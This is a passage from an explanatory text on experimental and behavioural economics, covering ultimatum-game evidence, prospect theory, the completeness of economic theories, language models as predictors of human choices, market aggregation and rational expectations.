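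Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton replied in 1985 that players learn to do what theory predicts. In their version of the bargaining game, a responder who refused an offer could propose a split of a smaller sum. When people who had played as responders became proposers, most made opening offers close to the predicted one. But the written instructions had told players that they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings, so some may have done so to be helpful.

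A proposer who offers half in the ultimatum game may be generous or may only fear a refusal. Experimenters separate these motives with the dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) cites an earlier survey of dictator games in which 36% of players gave nothing and the average gift was 28% of the money. In industrialised societies, ultimatum game offers average 40% to 50%. Fear of refusal therefore probably explains part, but not all, of what proposers offer.

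### Fifteen small-scale societies

Until the late 1990s, nearly all the players in these experiments were university students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, took the ultimatum game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. They recruited 564 pairs, who played for the local equivalent of at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about 25% among the Quichua of Ecuador to about 57% in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. Responders also differed a great deal:

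| Group | Average offer | Offers refused | Refused among offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |

The selfish model correctly predicted what responders did in about half of the societies. This is weak support where proposers offered nearly half, as among the Aché, because responders who care about fairness would also accept such offers. The Tsimane results are better evidence, since almost half of the offers were 30% or less and nobody refused.

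The model predicts that proposers will offer the smallest possible amount, but this was not common in any society. Henrich and colleagues also calculated the offer that would have earned a proposer the most in each society, given how often responders there refused each amount. The average offer was higher than this in every society where responders had refused at least one offer. Proposers who dislike risk might sensibly offer somewhat more than the calculated amount, so the gap does not measure generosity alone.

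The Gnau and their neighbours, the Au, refused offers above half nearly as often as offers below it. Henrich and colleagues connect this to local customs, under which accepting a large gift creates an obligation to the giver. They also found higher offers in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from working together. Age, sex and wealth explained little of how individual players behaved. The pattern across societies is only suggestive, because there were just 15 of them and the researchers ranked them on trade and cooperation from their own fieldwork. Still, an economist cannot measure how selfish students are and assume the same of everyone else.

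### A year's income at stake

Refusing 2 euros out of 10 is a cheap way to express annoyance, so critics wondered whether people would still do it if they had to give up more money. In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, Cameron (1995) raised the sum in Indonesia to three times the average participant's monthly spending. Responders seemed just as willing to refuse a given percentage as they were with smaller sums. Henrich and colleagues wrote in 2005 that the worry about stakes had "largely been put to rest".

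Six years later, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues studied the question again in villages in north-east India, in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*. The sums were 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 410 dollars. Proposers rarely make the low offers that would test a responder, so the experimenters designed the game to encourage such offers. Responders were less likely to refuse the same percentage when the stakes were high. According to a summary of the study, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders refused more than a quarter of offers when the sum was about a month's income, but only one in 24 when it was about a year's.

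Twenty-four decisions is a small sample, but the result suggests that the selfish model is nearly accurate for responders once a refusal costs them enough. The same does not hold for proposers. Larney and colleagues combined 31 studies of the two games, with 3,233 participants, and found that ultimatum offers differed by only 0.02 standard deviations between high and low stakes.

### What a refusal refutes

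A responder who refuses 2 euros isn't maximising her money, but she may still be maximising utility. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike ending up with less than others. In a simple version, the responder's utility is

*own money − α × (the other player's money − own money)*

whenever the other player has more, and simply her own money when the two have equal amounts.

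Suppose *α*, the weight she gives to being behind, is one half. If she accepts 2 euros out of 10, the proposer keeps 8 and her utility is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. If she refuses, both get nothing and her utility is 0, so she turns down the offer. She would accept 3 euros, which gives her 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. Her lowest acceptable offer is 2.50 euros.

Refusals therefore refute the premise that people care only about money, but not the axioms of consistent choice. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001), an earlier report on the 15 societies, accordingly states that its results do not require economists to abandon the rational-actor framework.

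Experiments can refute this particular utility function, however. With *α* at one half, it predicts that a responder will refuse any offer below 25%, whether the sum is 20 rupees or 20,000, but the Indian villagers accepted almost every offer at the highest stake. It also predicts that a responder will never refuse more than half, but the Gnau did. An economist can change the formula by letting *α* shrink as the stakes grow and by adding a cost of being in someone's debt. Each change makes the theory fit better, but the economist then needs new evidence to test it.

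### Prospect theory's account of risk

People's choices in the Allais problem contradict expected utility theory, and a concern for fairness cannot explain them because nobody else's money is involved. Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, replaces the utility of total wealth with a value function over gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now. It also replaces each probability with a decision weight, given by a weighting function.

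In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated both functions from the choices of 25 American graduate students. For the typical student they found (the sign ^ marks a power):

*v(x) = x^0.88* for a gain, and *v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88* for a loss;

*w(p) = p^0.61 ÷ (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)* for the probability *p* of a gain.

The 2.25 means that a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain, which is known as loss aversion. The weighting function gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

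Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, describes a gamble that Adrian Bruhin and colleagues offered to 179 people in Zurich in 2003. It paid 20 francs with a probability of 95% and otherwise nothing. Each person said what certain sum they would accept instead. With the estimates from 1992, the calculation runs:

1. The value of 20 francs is 20^0.88, or 13.96.
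2. The weight of a 95% chance is 0.793.
3. The value of the gamble is 0.793 × 13.96, or 11.07.
4. The certain sum with a value of 11.07 is 15.37 francs.

The average answer in Zurich was 15.16 francs. The gamble pays 19 francs on average, and the same value function with unweighted probabilities gives 18.87, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the weighting function. The weighting function also gives a 5% chance a weight of 13%, so a person would pay about 2 francs for a gamble that pays 1 franc on average, which helps to explain why people buy lottery tickets.

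This is only one gamble, and individual answers varied widely around the average, from 1 franc to 20. In each of their samples, Bruhin and colleagues classified about a fifth of the participants as weighing probabilities almost exactly as expected utility theory requires. The older theory describes these people well, but prospect theory describes most of the others better.

Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the questions from the 1979 paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, and published the results in 2020. They updated the currencies but otherwise kept close to the original method, including its use of imaginary sums. The original pattern reappeared for 94% of the questions, though often more weakly, and 12 of the 13 comparisons that had supported the theory did so again. The study is strong evidence that people in many countries answer these questions in the same way,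 but it does not show that the two functions will predict their answers to other questions.

Richard Thaler and Alex Imas looked at a wider set of findings in *The Winner's Curse* (2025), which Thaler had described in a series of articles on economic anomalies that began in 1987. They concluded that the basic laboratory results had held up well, including refusals in the ultimatum game, loss aversion and people's reluctance to part with things they own. These results alone don't show how much each effect matters outside the laboratory.

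### Whether experience removes the anomalies

In an experiment published in 2003, John List tested the endowment effect, people's reluctance to part with things they own, at a sports card show. He gave each person one of two pieces of sports memorabilia at random for filling in a survey, then offered to swap it for the other. Since chance decided who got which, about half should have received the one they liked less and accepted the swap.

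About 45% of professional dealers swapped, close to what the standard theory predicts. Fewer than a quarter of the other visitors did, but visitors who traded often behaved much like the dealers.

People who don't feel the endowment effect might be more likely to become dealers. List later induced some collectors to trade more and reported that they became more willing to swap, which suggests that they had learned. But card dealers, like Friedman's billiard player, get constant practice, so we can infer little from this evidence about people who buy a house once every twenty years.

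Experience also changes behaviour in public goods games, where each player can keep money or put it into a fund that the experimenter increases and divides equally. Henrich and colleagues report that students who play once contribute 40% to 60% of their money on average, but when the same group keeps playing, contributions fall towards zero. A model that assumes players are selfish therefore predicts the later rounds much better than the first. Players may have learned to be selfish or stopped contributing because others did, and the falling average alone doesn't show which.

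### Risk or difficulty

Ryan Oprea suggested in 2024 that people who seem to have unusual attitudes to risk may only be struggling with a hard calculation. He asked people to value sets of a hundred boxes, some of which contained money. In the ordinary version, a person received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the other, which Oprea called a deterministic mirror, the person received the average amount in the boxes for certain. If ten boxes hold 25 dollars each and the rest are empty, the mirror pays 2.50 dollars.

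A mirror involves no risk, so attitudes to risk cannot affect its value. Oprea nevertheless found that people overvalued mirrors when few boxes held money and undervalued them when most did, much as they did with gambles. People who showed this pattern strongly with mirrors tended to show it strongly with gambles too.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-examined the data in 2025 and reported that most participants had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Those who had made none valued the mirrors nearly correctly, but still valued the gambles as prospect theory predicts. Many of the others may have mistaken the mirrors for gambles.

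This is a serious objection, because Oprea's argument depends on people knowing that the mirrors carry no risk. A defender could answer that people who misread instructions also misread insurance policies, so economists have to predict the effects of confusion too. That would support the weaker claim that difficulty adds to the anomalies, but not the claim that it produces all of them. The dispute matters for forecasts because showing people how to calculate the value of a 95% chance should change their choices if they undervalue it because they can't do the calculation, but not if they dislike the remaining 5% risk.

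### Measuring what a theory misses

Showing that a theory is wrong does not tell an economist how much better another theory could do. People give different answers to the same question, so even a perfect theory of the typical person would make errors. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, separate the two problems by comparing a theory with the best rule that could use the same information. They define completeness as

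*(error of a naive rule − error of the theory) ÷ (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)*.

They applied it to 8,906 answers from the Zurich experiment, in which each person valued the same 50 gambles, half of them over losses. The naive rule predicts that people value a gamble at its average payoff. To find the lowest achievable error, the researchers predicted each answer from other people's average valuation of the same gamble. No rule based only on the prizes and probabilities can do noticeably better. They always estimated the theories' parameters on nine tenths of the data and tested them on the remaining tenth.

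| Rule | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout (naive rule) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Other people's average answer | 65.58 | 100% |

For prospect theory, the calculation is (103.81 − 67.38) ÷ (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 ÷ 38.23, or about 95%. Taking square roots expresses the errors in francs. The naive rule typically misses a person's answer by about 10.2 francs, prospect theory by 8.2 and the best achievable rule by 8.1. Prospect theory therefore captures almost everything that can be predicted from a gamble's description, but it still predicts any one person's answer poorly. To do better, a researcher needs to know something about the person, such as how she valued other gambles.

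### Why a high score can mislead

A model's completeness depends on the naive rule it is compared with. Einsiedler analysed the 25 Zurich gambles over gains, using the midpoint between the two prizes as the naive rule. Prospect theory scored 97% and expected utility 62%. Expected utility had scored 11% on all 50 gambles against the harder naive rule. Both of its scores are correct, so a reader learns very little from the percentage alone.

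A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost any answers. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) generated random sets of imaginary answers, assuming only that people prefer better gambles to worse ones. Prospect theory has only a few adjustable numbers, but it fitted many of these sets quite well too, so its 95% on real answers is less impressive than it looks.

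Einsiedler measured how much a theory's success depends on fitting it to the people whose choices it predicts. She drew the parameters from the range that earlier studies suggest instead of estimating them from the Zurich answers. Prospect theory's completeness fell from 97% to 64%, and expected utility's only from 62% to 52%. An economist predicting the choices of a new group should expect completeness closer to the lower figures. When Einsiedler drew the parameters evenly from all the values the theory allows, prospect theory did worse than guessing the midpoint. Most of its predictive power therefore comes from decades of parameter estimates rather than from the formula itself.

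*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* also covers situations without gambles over money, including unfamiliar games with three options for each player. The researchers tested a model in which some players choose at random, others respond to random players, and others respond to these simpler players. The model was about 68% complete for one large set of games, but 97% complete for games where one option was clearly the best reply to a random opponent. A model's measured completeness can therefore depend greatly on which games researchers choose.

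In the last case, people tried to write down sequences of eight coin flips that would look random. The researchers predicted the eighth flip from the first seven. The better of two economic theories, both of which assume that people expect heads and tails to even out soon, was only 24% complete. People's mistakes follow patterns that neither theory captures.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that several other studies have found economic models nearly complete on their own data. Such results need care because a theory that misses little in a narrow set of problems can miss a great deal in a wider one. The Zurich gambles, for example, all had only two outcomes.

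### Neural networks and ten thousand gambles

In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected people's choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and trained neural networks to predict those choices. Neural networks are flexible programs that learn patterns from examples. Some of the networks had to follow the form of an existing theory. For instance, one had to compute expected utility but could learn any utility function from the data. Others could also learn a weighting function.

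Networks that followed prospect theory predicted better than those restricted to expected utility, but networks that didn't have to follow prospect theory did better still. The most accurate ones let the value of an outcome depend on the other gamble in the pair, which prospect theory does not allow. The researchers then looked for a simpler rule that would do nearly as well. In their best version, people use a mixture of two utility functions and two weighting functions, and the pair of gambles affects which ones they use.

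The researchers used economic theories to decide what to let the networks learn, so economists did not have to abandon those theories for this work. The theories may also predict better than machine learning in new settings. Isaiah Andrews and colleagues compared how well economic models and machine-learning programs predict the value people place on gambles. The programs predicted better when trained and tested on the same kind of data, but the economic models were more reliable for new groups of people or new kinds of gamble.

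### Centaur and the dispute over explanation

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues went beyond gambles with a model called Centaur. They took a language model, a program trained to predict text, and trained it further on written descriptions of 160 psychology experiments, which covered more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than the specialised psychological models did.

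Centaur's developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Critics replied that it predicts human choices without explaining them. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that Centaur can repeat strings of digits far longer than anyone can remember, so it does not share the limits that shape human thought. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some experiments with an order always to choose the option marked J. On some tasks, Centaur still gave the answers that people had given under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the answers without relying on what the task was.

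The criticism is convincing as far as explanation goes. A program that works differently from people may match their choices in familiar experiments and fail in a new one, the same weakness Hausman found in judging a used car by its test drive. But prediction is still useful. Researchers can find the lowest achievable error by averaging other people's answers, but only if many people have faced the same question. Otherwise, a program such as Centaur can give a rough idea of how much a simple theory misses. Binz and colleagues used it this way, looking for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple rule did not, and then improving the rule.

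### Language models in place of people

Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) collects 15 studies that compared models with people in games, mostly using older models. The models tended to make more equal offers than people did and to refuse fewer unfair ones. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. In one study of the ultimatum game, models with greater reasoning ability played closer to the theoretical solution and less like people.

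Teo suggests that language models reproduce the textbook solution because it is in their training data, while people depart from it because they can't do all the calculations. This explanation fits the study of reasoning ability but not the prisoner's dilemma, where the model cooperated more than people did even though the textbook solution for selfish players is never to cooperate.

In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared eight newer language models and ten decision models with people in a survey of household spending, five economic games and a real experiment with job applicants. Decision models are a recent kind of AI that gives a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text.

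The language models often identified the most common human answer, but were poor at reproducing how much people differ. On the spending questions, all but two fitted the spread of human answers worse than a rule that makes all seven answers equally likely. In the games, several scored higher than real people on a test of how typical an answer is. This is possible because a model can get a high score by giving the most common answer every time, which no population does. The best decision models came closer to the human spread in all three settings, but were worse than the language models at identifying the typical answer in the games.

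The job applicants chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one, such as working from home, at wages that varied from person to person. The share who took the flexible job fell gradually as its pay fell. The best decision models predicted this gradual decline fairly well, but the language models tended to switch jobs almost all at once. An economist who used the language models to estimate how many workers a one-euro raise would attract could get an answer of nearly none or nearly all.

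Most of the models also made almost no choices that looked inattentive, whereas between 25% and 30% of the applicants had apparently chosen without paying attention. Saxena and colleagues add that the models had probably seen the published experiments during training, which would make the models look better than they are. They also cite a study in which language models accurately predicted the results of experiments published after the models' training had ended. That study tested predictions of treatment effects, such as how much a message changes people's average opinion. A model can predict such an average correctly and still misrepresent how widely people differ.

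## When individual departures from rationality cancel and when they spread

Economists mostly want to predict prices and totals rather than individual choices. A total may match the theory even when the individuals' behaviour does not, and this is the best argument for continuing to reason from economic man.

### Shoppers who choose at random

The American economist Gary Becker made this case in 1962 by imagining people who choose at random. Suppose each shopper has 100 euros to divide between bread and other goods, and every division is equally likely. If a loaf costs 1 euro, a shopper may buy anything from 0 to 100 loaves, and the average is 50. If the price rises to 2 euros, nobody can afford more than 50 loaves, so the average falls to 25. In general, the average purchase is half of income divided by the price (Peck, 2006).

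Demand falls as the textbook predicts, although nobody has decided to economise. If the shoppers choose again after the price rise, one in four will buy more bread than before, but in a large crowd the others outweigh them. Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational" (quoted in Tubaro, 2009, *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*).

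Peck adds that these averages are exactly what a utility maximiser would buy if she always spent half her income on bread. Evidence that shoppers are muddled therefore cannot refute the law of demand, and falling demand is not evidence that shoppers maximise anything.

Becker's argument predicts the direction of a change better than its size. His random shoppers spend an average of 50 euros on bread at either price, whereas real people spend more on insulin when its price rises and may stop buying a brand of biscuits when it becomes more expensive. The argument also takes the price as given. As Econlib recounts, the economist Israel Kirzner replied in 1962 that a market cannot reach equilibrium if everyone accepts the going price, so some people must act purposefully.

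### Traders with no strategy

In 1948 Edward Chamberlin reported a laboratory market in which buyers and sellers met at random and bargained in pairs. Prices varied widely, and the traders missed many of the possible gains from trade. In 1962 Vernon Smith reported experiments with a continuous double auction, in which buyers announce bids and sellers announce asking prices to everyone, and a sale takes place whenever a bid meets an asking price. Prices quickly approached the level at which supply equals demand, although the traders knew only their own costs or values.

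Tubaro gives an example of what a market has to achieve. Buyers value five units of a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers can supply five units at costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. At a price between 5 and 6, the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs, and the total gain is 24 − 9 = 15. If the buyer at 10 instead meets the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 meets the seller at 7, and so on, all five trades are profitable but the total gain is only 5. Economists define a market's efficiency as the share of the possible gain that traders achieve, which is 33% in the second case.

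Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder discovered by accident how little intelligence this matching can require. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recalls teaching a course on computerised trading after the 1987 stock market crash. His students wanted their programs to compete against one of his, so he and Gode wrote a one-line strategy. A seller asks a random price between her cost and 200 dollars, and a buyer bids a random amount between zero and his value. When twelve copies of the program traded with one another, efficiency was about 99%, practically the same as for the students, and Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake in their software.

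In the published study, Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared people with two kinds of random trader. One kind could not trade at a loss and the other could. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the efficiency they found in five markets with different costs and values:

| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
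|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 48.8% | 86.0% |
| Random, no losses | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| People | 99.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 90.2% |

A simpler auction shows why random bids can work so well. One collector values a painting at 100, and a large crowd of other bidders value it at 50. Everyone bids a random amount up to their own value, and the highest bidder wins. Somebody in the crowd will bid almost 50, so the collector wins only by bidding more than that, which happens half the time. The winner's value for the painting is therefore 75 on average.

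If the crowd values the painting at 90, the collector loses nine times in ten, but each defeat wastes only 10. If the crowd values it at 10, a defeat wastes 90 but happens only one time in ten. The expected waste is 9 in both cases, and it never exceeds 25, whatever the crowd's valuation. Sunder reports the same minimum efficiency of 75% for auctions in which bidders must honour their bids and the highest bid wins. The minimum rises to 81% if sellers also announce random prices and there are several rounds. Much of the efficiency that economists had credited to the traders' calculations comes from these rules.

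Gode and Sunder described the ban on losses as a budget limit, and so as a market rule. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that it is a form of rationality. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding money she does not have. But he does not know what the good is worth to her, and she may have more money than that, so she has to refuse bad trades herself. Removing the ban halved efficiency in Market 4, which supports their objection.

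Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices converge in these simulations. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders who avoid losses and 1.70 for people. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten had earlier argued that the random traders' average price comes close to equilibrium only if supply and demand respond about equally strongly to price. Gode and Sunder's result therefore supports the narrower conclusion that traders in a double auction who merely avoid losses can get the goods to the people who value them most, but need to learn something before the price settles.

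Even in a double auction with human traders, prices can stray far from an asset's true value. In some experiments, people trade an asset that pays a dividend each period for a fixed number of periods, so its true value falls as the end approaches. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes how prices frequently rise above that value and then crash. Unlike Gode and Sunder's traders, people in these experiments can resell what they buy, so a buyer may knowingly pay more than the asset is worth if she expects someone else to pay even more.

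### Whether to offset a mistake or copy it

Mistakes cancel in a large crowd if people are as likely to err in one direction as in the other. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, point out that many of the errors psychologists have found are systematic, so averaging does not remove them. The aggregate result then depends on how other people respond to those errors. Economists call actions strategic substitutes if one person doing more gives others a reason to do less, and strategic complements if it gives them a reason to do more.

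Commuting by car is a case of substitutes. Suppose 1,000 commuters can drive or take the train, and the two take equally long when 500 of them drive. If 200 commuters wrongly believe the train is always slower, they will drive every day. The other 800 compare the times, and only 300 of them drive. Traffic is then as heavy as if everyone were well informed.

In a bank run, withdrawals are complements, meaning that withdrawals by some depositors give others more reason to withdraw. A bank has 1,000 depositors with equal balances and can repay 200 at once, but would fail if it had to repay more. A false rumour prompts 250 depositors to demand their money. The other 750 may know that the rumour is false, but they also know that the bank is about to fail, so each has a good reason to join the queue.

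John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman developed the general theory in the 1980s. They showed that a few rational people can bring the total close to the rational prediction when actions are substitutes. When actions are complements, rational people partly imitate the less rational ones and so magnify their mistakes.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

A simple game shows how complements can make even clever people hard to predict. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to two-thirds of the average. The average cannot exceed 100, so nobody has a reason to choose more than 67. If everyone realises this, nobody should choose more than 44, and repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 30, then 20, and so on. If all the players are rational and this is common knowledge, they all choose zero.

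Rosemarie Nagel tested this game in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). First-round choices averaged about 37, with a median of 33. With that average, a number near 25 would have won, and zero would have been a poor choice. A player who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of 50 and should choose 33. One who expects the others to reason that way should choose 22. Nagel's *Experimental Results on Interactive Competitive Guessing* explained first-round choices by such limited chains of reasoning, and found that choices moved towards equilibrium when people repeated the game.

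The rational prediction was therefore wrong about the first round but much more accurate about later ones. A player who did not choose zero was not necessarily irrational, because she may have followed the whole argument and correctly doubted that everyone else had.

### A price cut that everyone expected

Fehr and Tyran found that the same doubt affected how people set prices. They put people in groups of four, where each person played a firm and chose a price from 1 to 30. Firms generally did best by charging more when the others charged more. Halfway through, the experimenters cut the money supply by two-thirds and gave everyone new earnings tables. The average equilibrium price fell from 18 to 6, but real earnings in equilibrium stayed the same. Players with rational expectations would have moved to the new prices at once.

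Some groups saw their real earnings in the tables, and their prices adjusted fairly quickly. Other groups saw sums of money that they had to correct for the price level. For example, 600 points at an average price of 15 and 200 points at an average price of 5 were both worth 40 in real terms. Prices in these groups took much longer to fall, and the players' incomes dropped by roughly half during the adjustment.

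Few players were confused about the tables. When each person played with three computers that responded rationally, prices fell quickly whichever table the person saw. Many people had evidently kept their prices high because they expected others to.

The experimenters then designed a version in which prices were substitutes, so a firm did best by charging less when the others charged more. They calculated what would happen if three players in each group expected last period's price to continue and the fourth was fully rational. Prices would take 11 periods to adjust with complements but only 2 with substitutes, because the rational player would overshoot and pull the average towards its new level. In the experiment, players facing substitutes adjusted almost immediately, and about 70% went straight to the new equilibrium. Fehr and Tyran suggest that people think harder when mistakes cost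 them more, as they do when the best response is very different from what the others are doing.

The rules of a market can also determine whether a careful minority can correct a price. Fehr and Tyran describe an asset that pays 500 if a company succeeds and 50 if it fails. Only 15% of companies succeed, and an analyst who is right 80% of the time predicts that this one will. For every 100 companies, she correctly identifies 12 successes and wrongly predicts success for 17 failures. The chance of success is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%, and the asset is worth about 235 on average.

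Most people in the experiment gave estimates closer to 80%, which would make the asset worth 410. A careful trader can profit by selling at that price, but she starts with only two units. To push the price down to 235 on her own, she would have to sell borrowed units, and some markets do not allow that.

### Consistent people, inconsistent totals

Mistakes are only part of the difficulty in moving from individuals to totals. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that even perfectly consistent people can produce almost any pattern of total demand. Their theorem concerns excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want minus the amount they already own. Individual rationality guarantees little more than this:

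- excess demand changes smoothly, without jumps, as prices change;
- it stays the same if all prices double, because the value of what people own doubles too;
- the goods people want to buy are worth as much in total as the goods they want to sell.

Total demand for bread may therefore rise when the price of bread rises. Suppose a baker owns 12 loaves and a dairy farmer owns 12 cheeses. Each of the baker's meals needs two loaves and one cheese, while each of the farmer's needs one loaf and two cheeses. Both want as many meals as possible.

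| Price of a loaf | Price of a cheese | Baker's meals | Farmer's meals | Loaves wanted | Cheeses wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.8 | 3 | 12.6 | 10.8 |

When the price of bread doubles, the farmer buys less of it. But the baker's loaves are now worth 24 instead of 12, and he wants to eat so much more bread that the two together want more than exists. If shortages raise prices, the price of bread will rise again and move further from the level at which supply equals demand.

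Together, these two people also fail the consistency test that each would pass alone. At the first prices they have 24 euros between them and choose the first combined basket, although the second would have cost 23.40. At the second prices they have 36 euros and choose the second basket, although they could have afforded the first, so no utility function fits both choices.

The theorem establishes what is possible but not how likely it is. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that total demand slopes downwards if people's incomes are spread out in a suitable way. Like Becker's result, this relies more on variety among people than on their individual rationality. Tubaro notes Sunder's conclusion, drawn from the theorem and his own experiments, that individual rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for orderly behaviour in the whole economy.

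### One household for a whole country

Many models of national economies nevertheless contain a single representative agent, an imagined household whose choices stand for everyone's. Alan Kirman's first objection to this, in 1992, was that people's combined choices may be ones that no rational individual would make, as with the baker and the farmer. A representative agent exists if everyone would spend an extra euro in the same way, since moving money from one person to another then leaves total demand unchanged. But poor households usually spend more of an extra euro than rich ones do.

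Kirman argued that even a representative agent whose choices match past economic totals may respond to a new policy differently from the people it represents, and may prefer one policy when all of them prefer another. An economist who judges a tax reform by the agent's welfare could then recommend a reform that nobody wants. A model with only one household also cannot be used to study inequality or debt between households.

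### Forecasting with everyone's wealth

Economists also have to say what the people in a model expect. Under rational expectations, which John Muth proposed in 1961, people's forecasts match the probabilities that the model itself implies. Consider farmers who must plant wheat before they know its price. If buyers want 120 − 20*p* tonnes at a price *p*, and farmers grow ten tonnes for every euro of the price they expect, then:

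- if farmers expect 6 euros, they grow 60 tonnes, and the price turns out to be 3;
- if they expect 4 euros, they grow 40 tonnes, and the price turns out to be 4.

Only a forecast of 4 euros leads farmers to plant an amount that makes the forecast right on average. Good or bad weather will move the price away from 4 in particular years. The assumption is fairly plausible here because farmers forecast one number, see the result every year, and gain by planting less if their neighbours expect too high a price.

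Moll (2024) argues in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* that the assumption becomes absurd in newer models with many households that differ in income and wealth. These models avoid Kirman's objection to the single household, but they give each household a far harder problem. Someone considering a mortgage wants to know future interest rates. In the model, those rates depend on who owns how much, because rich and poor households save differently, so she must forecast the wealth of the entire population.

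Even if she sorted households into only ten wealth classes and recorded the share in each to the nearest percentage point, she would need a plan for each of more than four trillion possible distributions. Mathematicians call the equation for the full problem the "Master equation", and some economists have nicknamed it the "Monster equation". Moll asks why anyone should believe that ordinary households solve a problem that economists' best computers cannot. Morgenstern had similarly complained in 1935 that perfect foresight would require people to master economic theory.

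Most people take out too few mortgages to become expert by practice, which weakens the defence that households behave as if they had solved the equation. Per Krusell and Anthony Smith offered a better defence in 1998. In their model, households that track only average wealth can forecast almost perfectly. Moll replies that real people do not forecast interest rates from average wealth either, and that economists should let the people in their models forecast prices directly.

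He does not claim to know how they should do this, but he sets three criteria for a replacement:

- **Tractability:** economists must be able to compute the model, and its people must not have to work out the rational forecast before departing from it.
- **Evidence:** the forecasts must agree with what economists know about how people form expectations, including their answers to surveys.
- **Adaptability:** expectations must change when the economy or its policies change, which is Moll's partial answer to the Lucas critique.

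Moll's candidates include people who extrapolate from past prices using simple statistics and people who learn by trial and error. He would still assume that people choose the best option given their forecasts. His strongest point is that rational expectations now make models so hard to compute that economists struggle to study financial crises with them. Early supporters valued the assumption partly because it made models easy to compute and compare with data.

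### What policymakers gain from these models

Economists who build models from individual decisions defend them by arguing that they make policy advisers state their assumptions. An adviser who says that a tax cut will raise spending has to specify who receives the cut, what those people expect to happen later and why they would not save the money. Others can then change one of these assumptions and see whether the advice still holds.

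In October 2026 the prize in economics went to Robert Hall and Michael Woodford "for microeconomic foundations of macroeconomic stabilisation". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2026), in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2026*, explained that older models relied on statistical links between economy-wide measures such as inflation and production, and that policies based on them failed in the 1970s. Hall and Woodford helped rebuild the models around households and firms that look ahead when they save or set prices. Central banks and governments around the world now use such models, and the Academy credits the models with helping to deal with later downturns.

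Syll (2026), in *‘Nobel Prize’ models*, calls the winning models "unsellable and totally useless" and describes them as representative-agent models. "Useless" is too strong, because a model in which firms look ahead can explain why a central bank's announcement may affect prices today, which a model based only on past statistical links cannot. But looking ahead does not require rational expectations, and Woodford himself surveyed alternatives in 2013.

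The distinction affects the advice a central bank receives. Fehr and Tyran's players knew about the cut in the money supply and tried to anticipate one another's prices. Groups that were shown their earnings as sums of money lost about half their income while prices adjusted, whereas an adviser who assumed rational expectations would have predicted an immediate and painless fall in prices.

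## Decisions whose possible outcomes cannot be listed

A household with rational expectations knows every possible future in the model and how likely each one is. In Savage's 1954 theory, people may instead use their own probabilities, however mistaken, but they still have to start from a complete list of what might happen.

### Savage's omelette

To apply the theory, a person needs to specify:

- states of the world, which are descriptions of how things might be that leave out nothing relevant;
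- consequences, meaning anything that may happen to her;
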